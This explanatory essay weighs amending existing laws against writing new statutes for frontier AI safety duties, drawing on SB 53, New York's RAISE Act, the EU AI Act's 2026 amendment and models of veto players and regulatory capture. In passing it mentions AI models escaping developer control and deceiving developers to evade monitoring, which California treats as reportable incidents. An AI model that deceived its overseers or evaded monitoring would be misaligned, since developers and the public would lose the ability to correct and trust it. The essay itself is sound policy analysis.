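# Should AI safety rules be built by amending existing laws or by writing new ones?

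## The question, the duties and the possible routes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very broad data and offer for almost any task. Legislatures usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, often together with the developer's revenue or spending. Frontier AI laws address a few extreme dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and leave everyday harms like biased hiring software to other rules.

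A legislature that wants developers to look for these dangers and report them must decide exactly what to require and where in the law to put the requirement. It can rely on an existing statute, amend that statute, or write a new one. This choice affects which agency enforces the duty, which companies it covers, whether it applies while a model is still in development or only once the company sells it, and how much else lawmakers have to renegotiate when they want to change it.

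### What the duties require

An early statement of the case came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They gave three reasons for regulating the developers of these models in particular. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once many people have access to it, and models spread quickly. All three are reasons to act early, before anyone has been hurt. Seven duties have come out of this line of thought, and they are the frontier safety duties that legislatures now argue about:

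- Safety framework: the developer writes a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic dangers, publishes it and follows it.
- Risk assessment: the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and judges what harm they could do.
- Incident reporting: the developer tells a public authority promptly when something has gone seriously wrong.
- Outside audit: the developer lets an independent third party check its models or its compliance.
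- Security of model weights: the developer protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering.
- Whistleblower protection: the developer may not silence or punish staff who report dangers or breaches of the law.
- Obeying an order to stop: the developer restricts, withdraws or recalls a model when an authority tells it to.

Laws that share one of these headings can differ a lot in strength. Incident reporting is one example. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets no fixed deadline but requires reporting "without undue delay". The definition of an incident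 matters as much as the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights are stolen by a spy service need not report the theft under that heading if nobody has been hurt so far. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring does count if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

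Rules on securing model weights vary in a similar way. EU law requires the developer to ensure an "adequate" level of protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. California and Illinois largely let the developer set the standard, requiring it to describe in its safety framework how it secures unreleased weights and then to follow that description.

Audits can check a company's compliance with the law or the models themselves. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the statute. In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document for showing compliance with the AI Act, promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. A developer with a dangerous model could pass a compliance audit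 if its paperwork were in order.

Whistleblower protection depends on who counts as staff. California's SB 53 protects employees but not contractors, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats as a serious limit because AI companies often hire contractors to probe models for dangers. The EU has the clearest version of an order to stop. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 contains no such power and relies on civil penalties.

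The three American states that have legislated, California, New York and Illinois, agree more closely on whom they cover. Their laws all start from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California and Illinois also define a catastrophe the same way, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

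### Four routes into law

Reinterpretation means applying an existing law to a new subject without changing its text. Officials can do this without a legislative vote. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, US agencies used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies produce face masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

Amendment changes the text of a law already in force. Critics often call this reopening, because the law goes back before the legislature. The Defense Production Act is again an example. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense".

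A stand-alone law is a new statute with its own scope, duties and enforcer. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, put nuclear technology under a new commission with its own powers.

A mixed law both creates something new and amends older statutes. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a board to oversee auditors and rewrote parts of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

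These routes overlap in practice. The pandemic mask orders reinterpreted existing law, but they relied on the broad definition that Congress had written in earlier amendments. The EU AI Act is a stand-alone law that also amended nine older regulations and directives, on subjects from aviation security to marine equipment. They are listed in its full title, which heads Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). SB 53 formally adds a chapter to California's Business and Professions Code, but that chapter has its own definitions and duties, so in substance it is a stand-alone law. A useful question about any statute is whether it takes the scope and enforcer of its AI duties from an older law or sets its own.

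The right route may also depend on the kind of AI. Anderljung and colleagues wanted targeted new regulation for frontier models. For narrow systems built to be dangerous, such as software that designs toxic compounds, they thought existing laws should already apply, and that amending those laws where they fell short was "appropriate and urgent".

### How the EU and the US make and change laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each work out their own amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then settle a single text in closed meetings known as trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both approve it. If the law is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. The Commission may fill in technical detail afterwards through secondary legislation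 and guidance.

An amending law goes through the same legislative process as a new one. The Commission proposed the first changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes how, after the negotiators had reached a deal, the Council's presidency could promise Parliament in a letter that the Council would approve the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged. Parliament did so on 16 June, and the text it adopted (European Parliament, 2026) became the final law. Because the bargaining is over by the time of such a vote, anyone who wants to influence the result has to reach the Commission before it proposes, or Parliament and the Council before the trilogues end.

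The changes to the AI Act were part of an omnibus, a bill that amends several laws, or many parts of one law, at once. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025 to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals. Any proposal to add a frontier duty to an existing EU law would come during this simplification campaign.

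In the United States, a bill starts in the House of Representatives or the Senate and goes to a committee, whose chair largely controls whether it advances. Most bills never leave committee. In the Senate, most bills that leave committee need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, although the final vote requires only a majority. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

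The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 midterms (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*). A letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November put their strength in the next Senate at up to 56 seats. Even with 56 seats, a frontier bill would need at least four Republican senators, and then either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The same obstacles protect existing statutes from bills that would weaken them.

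Once Congress has passed a statute, federal agencies write the detailed rules, usually after publishing a draft for public comment. An agency can use only the powers that statutes give it, and courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond them. So how far an agency can reinterpret an existing law to cover AI depends on how broadly Congress wrote that law.

The American debate also involves preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal "floor" displaces only weaker state rules, while a "ceiling" displaces stricter ones as well. Drafts in 2026 tied federal duties for frontier AI to limits on the states. A House draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A new federal statute could therefore add a federal duty while removing a stronger state one.

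### Rollback, capture and correction

Critics of amendment tend to confuse three things that need separate names. One is a rollback, which is any change that narrows a law's scope, lowers its requirements, delays them or weakens their enforcement. Readers can identify a rollback by comparing the old text with the new.

Deregulatory capture is a rollback that serves the regulated industry against the public interest and happens because of that industry's influence. Proving it takes more than the text of the change. It requires evidence that the public lost and that the industry's influence caused the change. Lobbying alone is weak evidence, since companies also lobby for sensible fixes.

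A correction fixes a real defect, such as a duty so vague that nobody can tell how to comply. Many corrections are also rollbacks, because the natural way to fix an unworkable duty is often to delay or narrow it.

The rewrite of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, can be read in two ways. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it within months. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), said the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", which presents the rewrite as a correction. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) gave another account, in which wealthy AI developers were behind the rewrite and legislators won back part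 of what the governor had wanted to cut. Both accounts can be partly true. To choose between them, one would want to know whether the vagueness troubled anyone other than the companies, whether the rewrite went further than fixing the vagueness required, and whose wording ended up in the statute.

An amendment can also loosen a law in one place and tighten it in another. The EU's 2026 changes postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (those used in listed sensitive areas or as safety parts of regulated products) and, in the same text, banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

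### The two claims, and the position in December 2026

Opponents of amending existing laws argue that reopening a whole statute to add one AI duty invites capture, because companies that dislike the other duties get a chance to attack them. This is easy to illustrate but harder to prove, because companies lobby on new bills too. The RAISE Act, for example, was a new law, and it lost much of its original content before it applied. Testing the claim requires comparing what existing laws lost when reopened with what new laws lost before enactment, and accounting for laws that weakened over time without being reopened.

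The argument against reinterpreting old laws, and to a lesser extent against amending them, is that they leave gaps. Every legal duty has a trigger, the fact that brings it into force, and older laws mostly have triggers such as selling a product or exporting an item. A developer can train a dangerous model and use it inside the company without doing either. The Institute for Law & AI asked whether existing US powers could support full oversight of frontier AI, and its short answer was "no". But it was considering a system for tracking and licensing chips, training and distribution, which is far more ambitious than the seven duties, so its answer doesn't settle whether an old law could cover, say, incident reporting. New laws can have gaps too. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market, whereas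 SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally.

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act is in force, and the EU has already amended it. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, and bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Several federal bills are pending, including the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. Any that this Congress does not pass before it ends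 in early January will lapse.

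## How reopening a law changes it

Opponents of reopening laws usually cite cases that went badly. Political scientists have a simple model of how legislatures change existing laws, which helps explain when a reopened law gets weaker or stronger.

In this simplified example, a law's strictness runs from 0, meaning no rules, to 100, the strictest rules anyone proposes. Everyone with a say has a favourite point on this scale and prefers outcomes closer to it. A lawmaker whose favourite point is 45 would rather have 50 than 60, and would find 30 and 60 equally good because each is 15 points away. If lawmakers cannot agree on a change, the existing law stays. The numbers in this example are invented, and real laws have many parts that do not reduce to one number.

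### One proposer and one decisive lawmaker

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied public budgets that an official body, such as a school board, proposes and voters accept or reject. Voters cannot amend the proposal. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law sets in advance, such as last year's budget.

Suppose a law's strictness is 60. The decisive lawmaker, whose vote determines whether a proposal gets a majority, wants 45. The proposer wants 30 and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The proposer offers 30, and the decisive lawmaker accepts it because 30 and 60 are equally far from 45. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. Otherwise, the proposer could offer 31.) The law loses half its strictness, although the decisive lawmaker wanted to remove only a quarter of it. If lawmakers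 can amend the proposal freely, someone will move to replace 30 with 45, a majority will agree, and the law will end at 45.

The same procedure can tighten a law. If the law is at 60, the decisive lawmaker prefers 75, and the proposer prefers 90, a proposal of 90 passes. If lawmakers can freely amend the proposal, the law rises only to 75.

Critics of reopening have a different situation in mind. The law is at 60, and an official who likes it there wants to add a duty for frontier AI that would move it to 70, but the decisive lawmaker wants 45. If the lawmaker can only accept or reject the proposal, they reject it and the law stays at 60. If the lawmaker can amend it, they move the law to 45, and the official would have done better to leave the law closed.

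The EU's procedure has elements of both versions. Parliament and the Council can amend the Commission's proposal, but once their negotiators settle a text in trilogue, the final votes come close to a take-it-or-leave-it choice. The power to make the offer therefore passes from the Commission to the negotiators.

The EU also needs more than one body to agree to a change. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls any person or body whose agreement is required a "veto player". Suppose the current level is 60, the Council wants 45 and Parliament wants 55. The Council would accept a cut to 30, but Parliament would accept nothing below 50, so a proposer who wants 30 has to settle for 50. Adding a third chamber that wants 50 would make no difference, because it would accept any cut that both of the others accept. A chamber that wants 60 or more would block every cut.

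Changing the voting rules can matter as much as changing the lawmakers. Until the late 1980s, the European Community's Council made decisions unanimously by convention, so any national government could block a law. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the member states passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years, according to *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000).

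### Members who can block

In the United States, the deciding votes are usually further from the middle. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that a bill's fate depends on the vote needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than the one that makes a bare majority. Magazinnik describes the sequence in her MIT lectures, *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator whose vote would end a filibuster then decides whether to let the bill pass. If it passes, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress may try to override a veto.

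Let the median be 50. On the strict side, the senator whose vote is needed to end debate on a weakening bill sits at 65. On the lenient side, the president wants very light rules, and the senator whose vote would override a veto of a stricter bill sits at 35. What happens to a law then depends on where it starts:

| Law before | Law after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | The senator at 35 prefers 50 to no rules |
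| 30 | 40 | The senator at 35 accepts nothing above 40 |
| 60 | 60 | The senator at 65 refuses any cut, and the median wants no increase |
| 70 | 60 | The senator at 65 accepts nothing below 60 |
| 80 | 50 | The senator at 65 finds 50 no worse than 80 |

Congress can't change any law between 35 and 65. Laws outside that range can move, and the more extreme they are, the further they move. Once amended, a law at 80 ends up weaker than one at 70, because the senator at 65 dislikes it enough to accept a larger cut. A subject that Congress has never regulated can go from 0 to 50, which makes a new statute look easier to pass than an amendment.

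State laws can change the starting point for a federal bill even when Congress has no statute of its own. Suppose states have set protection at 60 and developers follow the state rules nationwide. A federal bill that sets a ceiling at 50 would cut protection by 10 points, so the senator who prefers 65 votes against it. Without the state laws, the same senator would have voted for it. A floor at 50 would leave the state rules in place but add nothing where protection is already 60. Federal bills that combine frontier duties with preemption may have stalled partly for this reason. If the states had gone to 80, though, a ceiling at 50 could pass, so very strict state laws may be more exposed to preemption than moderate ones.

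The evidence for this model is mixed. Its central prediction is that Congress passes fewer important laws when the stuck range is wider, but earlier tests only weakly supported it. *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) separated landmark laws that divide legislators by ideology from those that do not, and found that the ideological ones fit the prediction. Frontier AI does not yet divide Congress neatly by ideology, so the model may be a poorer guide to it than to issues such as taxation.

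In both the European and the American version, reopening moves a law toward the coalition that holds power today. If the people who passed the law still control the decisive votes, they have little reason to weaken it. If an election has replaced them, reopening risks weakening the law when the new people want less regulation and is a chance to strengthen it when they want more. In the American example, a shift in the strict blocking senator's position from 65 to 55 is enough to bring a law at 60 down to 50. Someone deciding whether to reopen a law therefore has to compare the coalition that passed it with the one that would amend it.

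### What the line leaves out

Bundling changes into one bill can help a proposer pass a change that would fail on its own. Suppose a lawmaker values simpler paperwork for small firms at 5 points and counts a weaker audit duty as a loss of 3. This lawmaker would accept the paperwork change and reject the audit change if they were offered separately, but would accept a bill containing both because it brings a net gain of 2. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, acknowledges that bundling can make different laws more consistent but warns that it makes scrutiny harder. It advises Parliament to insist on being able to amend each change separately.

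A proposer who can make repeated proposals has even more power. Take three legislators dividing 100 euros by majority vote. At first A has nothing, while B and C have 50 each. A proposes 49 for A, 51 for B and nothing for C, and B votes yes. Then A proposes 99 for A, nothing for B and 1 for C, and C votes yes. B would have done better to refuse the first offer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a broad class of such problems the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even when the voters think ahead. The proposer in the paper faces no amendments, which makes her stronger than the Commission. Still, the result is a reason to look at a series of omnibus bills together rather than one at a time.

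A deadline strengthens a proposer by making the result of rejection worse. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters accept a larger budget than they would like when rejecting it would mean no spending at all. Most voters can be better off if the proposer may spend a modest sum without their approval. The same applies to a law whose duties are about to start before anyone is ready to comply. The lawmaker at 45 may consider that as bad as a law at 70, and would then accept a law as low as 20, where the limit was 30 before. The EU negotiated its 2026 changes to the AI Act under this kind of deadline. A proposer has less to threaten with if the law already sets out what happens when preparations run late.

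Once a bill is moving through a legislature, other people can add unrelated provisions to it. A senator who would otherwise block a weaker AI rule may let it through because the same bill includes disaster relief for the senator's state. The Irish Examiner opinion article *The dark side of EU deregulation* objects to the EU's omnibus bills, arguing that each bill should deal with one subject. Unrelated additions can also strengthen a law, as the ban on sexual-image tools did in the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act.

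The line also assumes that lawmakers know where a proposal sits on it. If only the proposer knows, lawmakers can mistake a cut to 30 for a cut to 50. An impact assessment, a published study of a proposal's likely costs and benefits, makes that mistake less likely. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), none of the omnibus proposals that the Commission had made by early November 2025 had a proper one. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the later AI proposal for the same reason.

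The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) examined three sets of proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, including its first omnibus, on corporate sustainability. The Commission's rules allowed it to skip steps in urgent cases but did not define urgency. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the omnibus, although even the fast-track procedure allows 48. The Ombudsman concluded that the shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to hurry and promised to record and explain future exemptions.

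In April 2026 the Commission published criteria for urgency, one of which is "political context creating a need for urgent action". The law professor Alberto Alemanno argues in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the reform makes the shortcuts of 2025 standing practice. The reform also treats amendments differently from new laws. Major new initiatives and substantial revisions still need a full assessment, while changes that "optimise" an existing law need a lighter one, and the Commission itself decides which category a change falls into. An amendment can therefore reach Parliament with less evidence than a new law would need. This does not prove that the resulting laws were worse, but it leaves less evidence for judging whether they were.

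Finally, the model treats everyone's favourite point as fixed, but companies spend money to change those points. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups are much better at this than others. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $3 to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having, because its benefits total $900 million and its costs $500 million. But each developer has reason to spend millions fighting it, and hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to defend a rule worth $3 to them.

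A take-it-or-leave-it offer magnifies the effect of such lobbying. If the decisive lawmaker wants 55, a proposer can bring a law at 60 down only to 50. If lobbying moves the lawmaker 10 points, to 45, the proposer can bring the law down to 30, which is 20 points lower.

Lobbyists can weaken a new bill too, but amendments may be more vulnerable because of their timing. Legislatures often pass safety laws after a scandal or disaster, while the public is paying attention, and amend them later, when mainly the regulated companies are still paying attention.

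### Evidence that would show capture

The best-known theory of industry influence is about companies that want regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it, for example by keeping competitors out. People now associate him with the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he did not use the phrase in that article. Fears about frontier AI laws are mostly about deregulatory capture, in which companies use their influence to weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture" and think much of the recent debate about capture has been about it.

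They also think people diagnose capture too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission that enforced it to adopt the railroads' view. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted.

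Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence, which can serve as a test for any change to a law:

1. Purpose: what public purpose did the law serve? The answer has to be specific enough for evidence to prove it wrong.
2. Direction: did the change move the law away from that purpose and toward what the regulated companies wanted?
3. Cause: did the companies knowingly work for the change, and did their work plausibly cause an appreciable part of it?

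A change that meets all three conditions is capture. If the evidence covers only purpose and direction, the change is a rollback that suits the industry, and capture is possible but unproven. If the change did not move the law away from its purpose, it may be a correction, even if the companies liked it.

The first question is hard because, as Engstrom (2013) points out, every claim of capture depends on some view of the public interest and on a difficult judgment about what policy would otherwise have been. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that Congress wrote into its statutes as the standard. That works well when an agency strays from its statute, but less well for amendments, because the legislature wanted the amended text too. For amendments, the original law's purposes are a starting point to check against independent evidence about the harm the law was meant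 to prevent.

Carpenter warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, that a policy can match an industry's wishes for reasons other than the industry's influence. Officials may be representing voters who agree with the industry, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. As with New York's RAISE Act, it matters whose wording ended up in the law and who else wanted the change, and also whether lawmakers changed their position after meeting companies. Complaints from the losing side are weak evidence of capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, studied 41 rules and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration and found that those who had failed to get their way were more likely to call the process captured.

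This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the US airline industry, as probably the closest American case, and even there they say cause is hard to prove. They also think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can hold legislators to account. In the example where a law falls from 60 to 30, applying the test would mean asking why the decisive lawmaker wanted 45, since a lawmaker who won an election promising lighter rules is doing what voters asked.

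Agencies can also weaken a law that nobody has reopened. Carpenter and Moss give an example of corrosion from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. A law is still worth repairing if its capture is weak, which Carpenter and Moss define as leaving the public better off with the regulation than without it. They call capture strong when it would be better to abolish or replace the regulation.

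### Learning and correcting

Defenders of reopening reply that lawmakers need to be able to fix mistakes. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stable laws are good. Whether people welcome stability depends on whether they like the existing law, and an outside shock can turn a good law into a bad one. The defenders' reply is stronger when the subject of a law changes quickly, and frontier AI changes very quickly.

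A law can weaken without any amendment. Suppose a statute starts at 60 and covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the statute's real strictness might drift down to 40. In the American example, Congress cannot change a law at 40. The senator at 65, who protected the law from cuts when it stood at 60, would welcome a repair, but the senator at 35 prefers 40 to anything stricter and would uphold a veto. Congress could bring the law back up to 50 if it drifted all the way to 20, but by then it would have nearly stopped working.

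Lawmakers can also learn that a rule was too strict. If a reporting duty makes an agency process too many trivial incidents, a lawmaker who wanted 60 may reasonably come to want 50. On the line, this shift looks the same as one caused by lobbying, and only evidence about why the lawmaker changed position can distinguish the two.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė suggest relying on guidance, standards and templates where these are enough, and reopening legislation only where that is necessary and proportionate. An unclear reporting form can be fixed by rewriting the form, but a compute threshold that no longer covers dangerous models may need an amendment, unless the original law let an agency update it.

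## The EU AI Act, reopened before it fully applied

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules were to apply in stages. Bans on the most harmful uses of AI began in February 2025, along with a duty on companies to teach their staff about AI. Rules for general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI systems, the largest part of the act, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. On 19 November 2025, before any of the high-risk rules applied, the Commission proposed amending the act.

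The AI Act contains both the high-risk rules and the EU's frontier safety duties, which apply to developers of the most capable models. Once the act was open to amendment, lawmakers could change either set. The 2026 amendment is therefore the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether reopening a law endangers its frontier duties.

### Late standards

A company with a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and let people oversee it. The act states these requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write the details. Authorities presume that a company complies if it follows a standard the EU has officially published.

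By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the drafting committee had indicated that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the first companies would have to comply. National governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission argued in its formal proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that these delays would raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation.

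Public authorities caused some of the delay. If standards are late, the act lets the Commission write substitutes, called common specifications. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, lists late specifications and late guidance alongside late standards as reasons for postponing the duties.

Late standards are a reason to postpone the duties that depend on them, but the proposal did much more. It would have ended companies' duty to teach staff about AI, deleted a registration duty, extended concessions for small firms to mid-sized ones, and let companies use sensitive personal data more widely to detect bias. But it would also have given the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, authority over more AI systems.

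*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, puts the Commission's expected savings at no more than €429.5 million a year. The staff-training change accounted for €222.75 million and the later start dates for between €68 million and €204 million. The largest saving therefore came from changing a duty that had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any technical standard. The mid-sized firms would save another €2.5 million, leaving less than €1 million a year for all the other changes, including the registration one.

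The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no policy options to compare. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidelines require an assessment whenever it has a choice between options. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, initiatives in the Commission's work programme, where it had announced this package, should also generally have one. There were options to compare, since Parliament and the Council later chose different ones on several points.

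The Commission published a staff paper with cost estimates and held consultations. Its main call for evidence ran for four weeks and drew 513 responses. Business representatives asked for later dates for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and citizens objected. Small and medium-sized firms mostly asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. That weakens the argument that the Commission had to reopen the act for their sake, although guidance alone could not have changed a start date written into the act.

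### Eight months from proposal to law

On the same day as the AI proposal, the Commission proposed a second omnibus to amend EU rules on data and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) calls the whole set of measures the seventh omnibus and says it aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, by the end of 2029.

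An omnibus of this kind starts from a savings target and looks for savings across many laws. The usual alternative is to evaluate a law before proposing changes to it. The Commission planned a broad review of its digital laws, which it calls a "fitness check", but its consultation stayed open until March 2026, months after the Commission had proposed the amendments.

Handling AI separately from data let lawmakers move faster. According to the Council of the EU, negotiators gave the AI changes "utmost priority" because the high-risk rules were about to start. Without a deal by 2 August 2026, companies would have had to comply without standards, so the package as a whole was hard to reject.

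The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs five days later, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a delay over how the act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

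Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the publication date of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect three days later, six days before the deadline.

The majority was large, but Szczepanski reports in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the far-right Patriots for Europe refused to back the final compromise and that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained.

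### What the amendment changed

| Weakened or delayed | Strengthened | Proposed but rejected | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for sensitive uses: from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | New ban on AI that makes intimate images of real people without consent | Deleting the registration duty for systems that companies declare not high-risk | Duties on all general-purpose models |
| High-risk duties for AI in products: from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | New ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material | Start dates that depend on a Commission decision | Extra duties on models with systemic risk |
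| Staff-training duty: companies must "support" AI literacy, not ensure it | AI Office supervises more systems, with powers to inspect and fine | Removing the staff-training duty from companies altogether | The Commission's power to update the compute threshold |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | New fines for suppliers that withhold information from makers of high-risk systems | A looser test for using sensitive data to detect bias | The Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model and to fine its developer |

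The delay has a permanent effect because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment moved this cut-off along with the start dates. It also clarified that once a company has sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling units of the same design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep it outside the rules as long as its design stays essentially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

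The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other support was ready, or twelve months after for AI in products. They would start no later than 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Lawmakers dropped this mechanism and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. That gave companies certainty, but the duties may start later than they would have under the proposal. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules for hiring tools would have started in July 2027, five months earlier than they now will.

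The Commission had proposed that governments and the Commission itself should encourage staff training, with no duty on companies. The final law keeps a duty on companies that make or use AI systems, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The negotiators narrowed the definition of "safety component", a change the Commission had not proposed. AI inside a product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the new wording, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is not one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that schedules a lift's trips to save energy is probably outside the rules, while AI that could make the lift doors close on someone is inside. The Commission had told lawmakers that its amendments would not affect which systems the act covers. The negotiators did change which systems it covers,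 and they also moved machinery largely out of the act's direct reach and into the separate machinery safety law.

The two new bans were not in the proposal either. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban on "nudification" to a scandal involving Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. People may not use any AI system to make such material.

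The AI Office now supervises most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, copy records, order access to a system and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with an order. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The final law requires adequate resources for the office but does not name a sum.

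A company whose system is used in a sensitive area can decide that it is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but it must then register that decision in a public EU database. The Commission proposed deleting this registration duty, leaving only an internal document that authorities could request. Lawmakers kept the duty but removed the short summary of the company's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the form. The public can still see which exemption a company relies on.

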